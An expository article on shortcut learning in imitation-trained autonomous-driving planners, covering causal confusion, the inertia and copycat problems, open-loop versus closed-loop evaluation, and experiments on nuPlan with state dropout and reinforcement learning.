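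Even when everything is measured from the moving car, a network that receives the relative velocities of other objects can recover the car's speed. As with the fixed landmarks in the game of Tag, a parked van appears to approach at the car's own speed.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known account of the problem. It describes a hypothetical car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images of the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. When the dashboard is covered, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better despite having less information.

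*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the same example in terms of a hidden common cause. A hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light. The light and the next braking action stay correlated as long as the human driver responds to hazards. Once the network is driving, the light depends on the network's own actions, and the correlation no longer helps.

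De Haan and colleagues trained networks on demonstrations of five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. One version of each network also received the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. These versions either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately than the others but scored lower when they played.

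They also cite a 2019 driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two identical networks received overhead pictures of the scene, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
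| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55, but the network that did worse on the recordings did better on all three driving measures. A list of recent positions provides velocity information even if velocity is never calculated.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding the harmful inputs by experiment. They train one network to act on any subset of its inputs by randomly switching inputs on and off during training. They then run it with different subsets and keep the inputs associated with high rewards. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so they fit a simple model in which each input adds to or subtracts from the expected reward. On two control tasks, the method needed only tens of trial runs to approach the performance of a network that had never received the previous action.

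The method's success depends on the coordinates, and in one task changing them made the shortcut harder to remove. The task was to drive a car up a hill, and the input was three numbers, one of which was the previous action. A fixed random rotation turned each number into a mixture of all three, so switching one off no longer removed the previous action cleanly. The average reward fell from −137 to −145, and from −140 to −165 in a variant that asked an expert for the right action instead of using rewards.

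### The inertia problem

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) measured a failure in which the car stops and never restarts, which they named the inertia problem. They trained networks in CARLA, a driving simulator, on recordings of an automated expert. Each network received one camera image, the current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In their NoCrash test, the car had to reach a destination within a time limit without a collision, in an empty town, in regular traffic or in dense traffic.

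Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures grew as the training data increased from 2 to 100 hours. In most conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours had the highest success rates. Codevilla and colleagues explain that extra hours of driving mostly repeat common behaviour, so the variety of the data grows more slowly than its volume. More examples of waiting at red lights strengthen the link between being stationary and not accelerating.

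Training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image alone, in addition to setting the controls, partly corrected the problem, though some cars still got stuck. This extra task trains the image-processing part of the network to detect cues related to speed, such as free road ahead or the colour of a traffic light, so the controls depend less on the speed reading. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The last two gains are uncertain because results in dense traffic varied by several points between runs.

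A network's random starting values also affected which fault it developed, so the recordings were evidently consistent with more than one driving rule. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. One often ran into other vehicles, while the other had fewer collisions but ran out of time more often because it tended to stop even when there was no danger.

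Those two networks show why a falling inertia rate alone does not prove that a remedy works. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that a car that applies more throttle gets stuck less often but is more likely to hit something, so the paper adds the inertia and collision rates together.

A network that receives several successive observations can copy the driver's previous action even without a speed reading. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem and demonstrates it in several simulated environments. It proposes a form of adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn against each other. This greatly reduced copying on six control tasks with lists of numbers as input, but the improvement was not yet significant with images.

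### Why open-loop scores reward copying

An open-loop test resets the car to the recorded position and speed at every moment, so each input already contains the result of the driver's latest decision. Most recorded driving is also uneventful. Suppose the driver cruises 90% of the time, with an acceleration of only 0.1 metres per second squared, and brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared the other 10%. A program that always predicts constant velocity, and so never brakes, is off by 0.45 metres after three seconds when the driver is cruising and by 4.5 metres when the driver is braking. Its average error is still less than 0.9 metres.

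*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhiqi Li and colleagues, 2024) made this criticism prominent. "Ego status" means the car's own motion, such as its speed. *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Jia and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a challenge to open-loop evidence, on the grounds that the recorded driving is unbalanced and the measures of error are limited.

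Sun and colleagues tested this with a real car. When their planner received the car's past motion but no target speed, its average open-loop error was 0.56 metres, and it passed none of the closed-loop tests of lane keeping and turning. Adding a target speed for three seconds ahead raised the error slightly, to 0.63 metres, but the planner then passed 80% of the straight sections and 75% of the turns. A target speed can indicate that a stationary car should move, regardless of its past motion.

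Sun and colleagues' results for past motion itself are harder to interpret. Given the target speed but no past motion, the planner passed 65% of the straight sections and none of the turns, so some history seems to have been useful. They write that history improves the open-loop error, but in their table the version without history has the smallest error, 0.34 metres.

They also ran several planners in a 30-kilometre road test. UniAD, a published planner that they retrained, had an average open-loop error of 0.92 metres after three seconds, compared with 1.67 metres for one of their own. On the road, UniAD needed an intervention about every 0.3 kilometres, and their own planner about every 4.3 kilometres. The comparison is somewhat unfair to UniAD, because they switched off the component that normally corrects its planned path. Still, it shows that planners can rank in the opposite order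 on the road from their order in an open-loop test.

The same weakness affects the choice of a coordinate frame. Sun and colleagues compared two frames centred on the car, one with axes pointing east and north and the other aligned with the car's heading. The compass frame gave an open-loop error of 0.39 metres, against 0.95 for the heading frame, or 0.63 after rescaling. They attribute the difference to the fact that most movement in the heading frame is forwards and little is sideways. However, their system is meant for daily commutes, and on a familiar route a compass direction can also indicate which street the car is on. That cue would improve the score in an open-loop test on similar routes.

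### Motion inputs on the nuPlan benchmark

The most detailed comparison of motion inputs is *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It uses nuPlan, which combines about 1,300 hours of real driving in four cities with a simulator for closed-loop tests. The paper compares versions of one transformer that were given different information about the car they controlled. Every version also received a map, the traffic lights and the recent movements of other road users, and planned the next 8 seconds.

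All scores run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures agreement with the recorded driver. The closed-loop score combines safety, progress, comfort and similar criteria over 15 seconds of simulated driving. Other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car. The table shows results for 280 randomly chosen scenarios.

| Information about the planner's own car | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
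|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| The same, with velocity | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| The same, with velocity and acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
| The same, with velocity, acceleration and steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

Using past motion gave the best open-loop score and by far the worst closed-loop scores. Using a single reading of the current velocity lowered closed-loop scores much less, by four to five points. Adding acceleration and steering angle recovered some of that loss with replayed traffic. Differences of two or three points mean little, because the paper reports two scores, 77.52 and 74.79, for the version with all the readings in reacting traffic.

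The best closed-loop planner received almost no information about its own motion. Cheng and colleagues measure the whole scene relative to the car, so the car is always at the origin and its position inputs barely vary. Every version used these relative coordinates, but the others still depended on the car's motion.

Cheng and colleagues changed only the steering reading in one left turn, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, and kept the map and traffic the same. The version of the network that received all the readings then planned a path that left the road. It had apparently learned to continue whatever turn the steering reading indicated.

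### State dropout

Cheng and colleagues kept the motion readings as inputs but used a method called state dropout during training. It converts each reading into a separate vector and deletes it at random with a fixed probability, but never deletes position or heading. An attention component combines the remaining vectors. After training, the network receives all the readings. With three motion readings and a deletion probability of 75%, all three are missing in about 42% of training examples (0.75³), so the network often has to plan from the road and the traffic alone.

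Dropout raised the closed-loop score from 83.19 to 86.48 with replayed traffic and from 74.79 to 80.59 with reacting traffic. The open-loop score fell from 88.55 to 87.07, so an engineer who judged by that score would have rejected dropout. With replayed traffic, the closed-loop score increased with the dropout rate, from 81.70 at 25% to 83.71 at 50% and 86.48 at 75%.

The planner with dropout also did slightly better than the one that received only position and heading, so the motion readings seem to have helped. But on a separate set of difficult scenarios with reacting traffic, it scored lower, with 61.70 against 63.14 for position and heading alone.

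De Haan and colleagues had found random deletion less effective. It helped in their control tasks, but less than selecting the inputs by trial runs, and it improved performance in only one of the three video games. Their version deleted any input, including the ones the network needed, whereas Cheng and colleagues deleted only the suspected shortcuts. Cheng's method requires an engineer to know which inputs to suspect.

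Another experiment shows how the coordinate frame and the motion shortcut interact. Imitation planners often train on disturbed examples, in which the engineer moves the car slightly off its recorded path so that the network learns to steer back. If the engineer leaves the origin at the old position, the car's position in the network's input is, say, half a metre from the origin, which never happens in use. Cheng and colleagues compared this with moving the origin to the car's new position, a form of canonicalization. The table gives closed-loop scores with replayed traffic.

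| Planner | No disturbance | Disturbed, old origin | Disturbed, origin moved to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading only | 71.86 | 74.28 | 85.99 |
| With velocity and acceleration | 80.67 | 79.85 | 81.76 |
| With all motion readings and dropout | 77.28 | 77.70 | 86.48 |

Moving the origin added 9 to 12 points for the two planners that could not rely on motion readings, but only 2 points for the planner that could. The change therefore helped most after another method had weakened the velocity shortcut. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the main weakness of the planner that gained only 2 points was that it extrapolated the car's motion, which a better choice of origin does not correct.

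### The same readings under two training methods

If a network copies the car's current speed because imitation rewards copying, a different training method might let it use that speed properly. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this on nuPlan in *DriveMLP*, using a small multilayer perceptron with 2.3 million parameters. They trained it by behavioural cloning and by reinforcement learning, each with and without the car's velocity, acceleration, steering angle and turning rate as inputs. They also trained a small transformer by cloning. They scored the models on closed-loop driving among replayed traffic.

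| Network and training | Without the car's own motion | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, imitation | 61.25 | 54.76 | −6.49 |
| Multilayer perceptron, imitation | 54.90 | 53.64 | −1.26 |
| Multilayer perceptron, reinforcement learning | 78.79 | 90.38 | +11.59 |

In the reinforcement version, the network drives a simulated car while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. At every step it earns a reward for staying close to the recorded driver:

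r = 0.7·exp(−δ/(3κ)) + 0.3·exp(−|Δv|/4)

Here δ is the distance between the simulated car and the recorded one, κ is the distance the recorded car moved in the last step, and Δv is the difference in speed in metres per second. The reward for a perfect match is 1. If the recorded car has left the traffic light and reached 8 metres per second while the simulated car is still standing there, twelve steps' travel behind, the reward is about 0.05. It stays low as long as the simulated car doesn't move, whereas in cloning the same failure would have counted as one wrong frame.

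The result is good evidence that motion readings are not harmful in themselves. The same four readings that did not help the perceptron under imitation raised its score by more than 11 points under reinforcement learning. The fairest comparison is between the two perceptrons, where the loss under imitation was small enough to be chance. The transformer had the larger loss, but it had only about 500,000 parameters, and Canevaro and colleagues do not report results for it under reinforcement learning both with and without the readings. Comparing the transformer's fall with the perceptron's rise therefore mixes the effect of training with that of the network.

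Both imitation-trained networks also drove poorly, so their results might not apply to better ones. But Canevaro and colleagues cite a similar loss of about 10 points in Diffusion Planner, an imitation-trained system that scores 89.87 without these readings.

Reinforcement learning exposed the network to the results of its own mistakes, but it also differed from imitation in other ways. Imitation used 1 million scenarios, while reinforcement learning used about 270,000 longer ones and roughly 4.7 times as much computing. Reinforcement learning also ended a run with a penalty when the car crashed or left the road, which gave the network information that imitation lacked. Removing the crash rule lowered the score from 90.38 to 80.08, and removing the off-road rule instead lowered it to 80.76. Each of these losses is nearly as large as the gain from the motion readings.

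The timing of decisions may also have mattered. During reinforcement learning, the network chose an action once a second and the simulator repeated it for ten steps. Drivers' actions change more over a second than over a tenth of a second, so the last action predicts the next one less well when decisions are a second apart. Training with two decisions a second lowered the score to 85.13, but Canevaro and colleagues did not test whether it also changed the benefit of the motion readings.

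Even without the readings, the perceptron scored 24 points higher with reinforcement learning than with imitation, so the velocity shortcut cannot account for most of imitation's disadvantage. Small errors also lead a cloned driver into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes larger errors. If the average error per step is ε over T steps, a standard bound on the total loss is 2T²ε for cloning and Tε for DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner in the situations the learner gets into. Canevaro and colleagues argue that their reward has a similar benefit without the expert.

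These experiments do not show that reinforcement learning is necessary. Cheng and colleagues trained their planner by imitation alone, and with state dropout it used the motion readings without losing closed-loop performance on the random scenarios. Canevaro and colleagues did not include dropout in their comparison, and they reported the effect of the readings only in replayed traffic, the condition their network was trained in.
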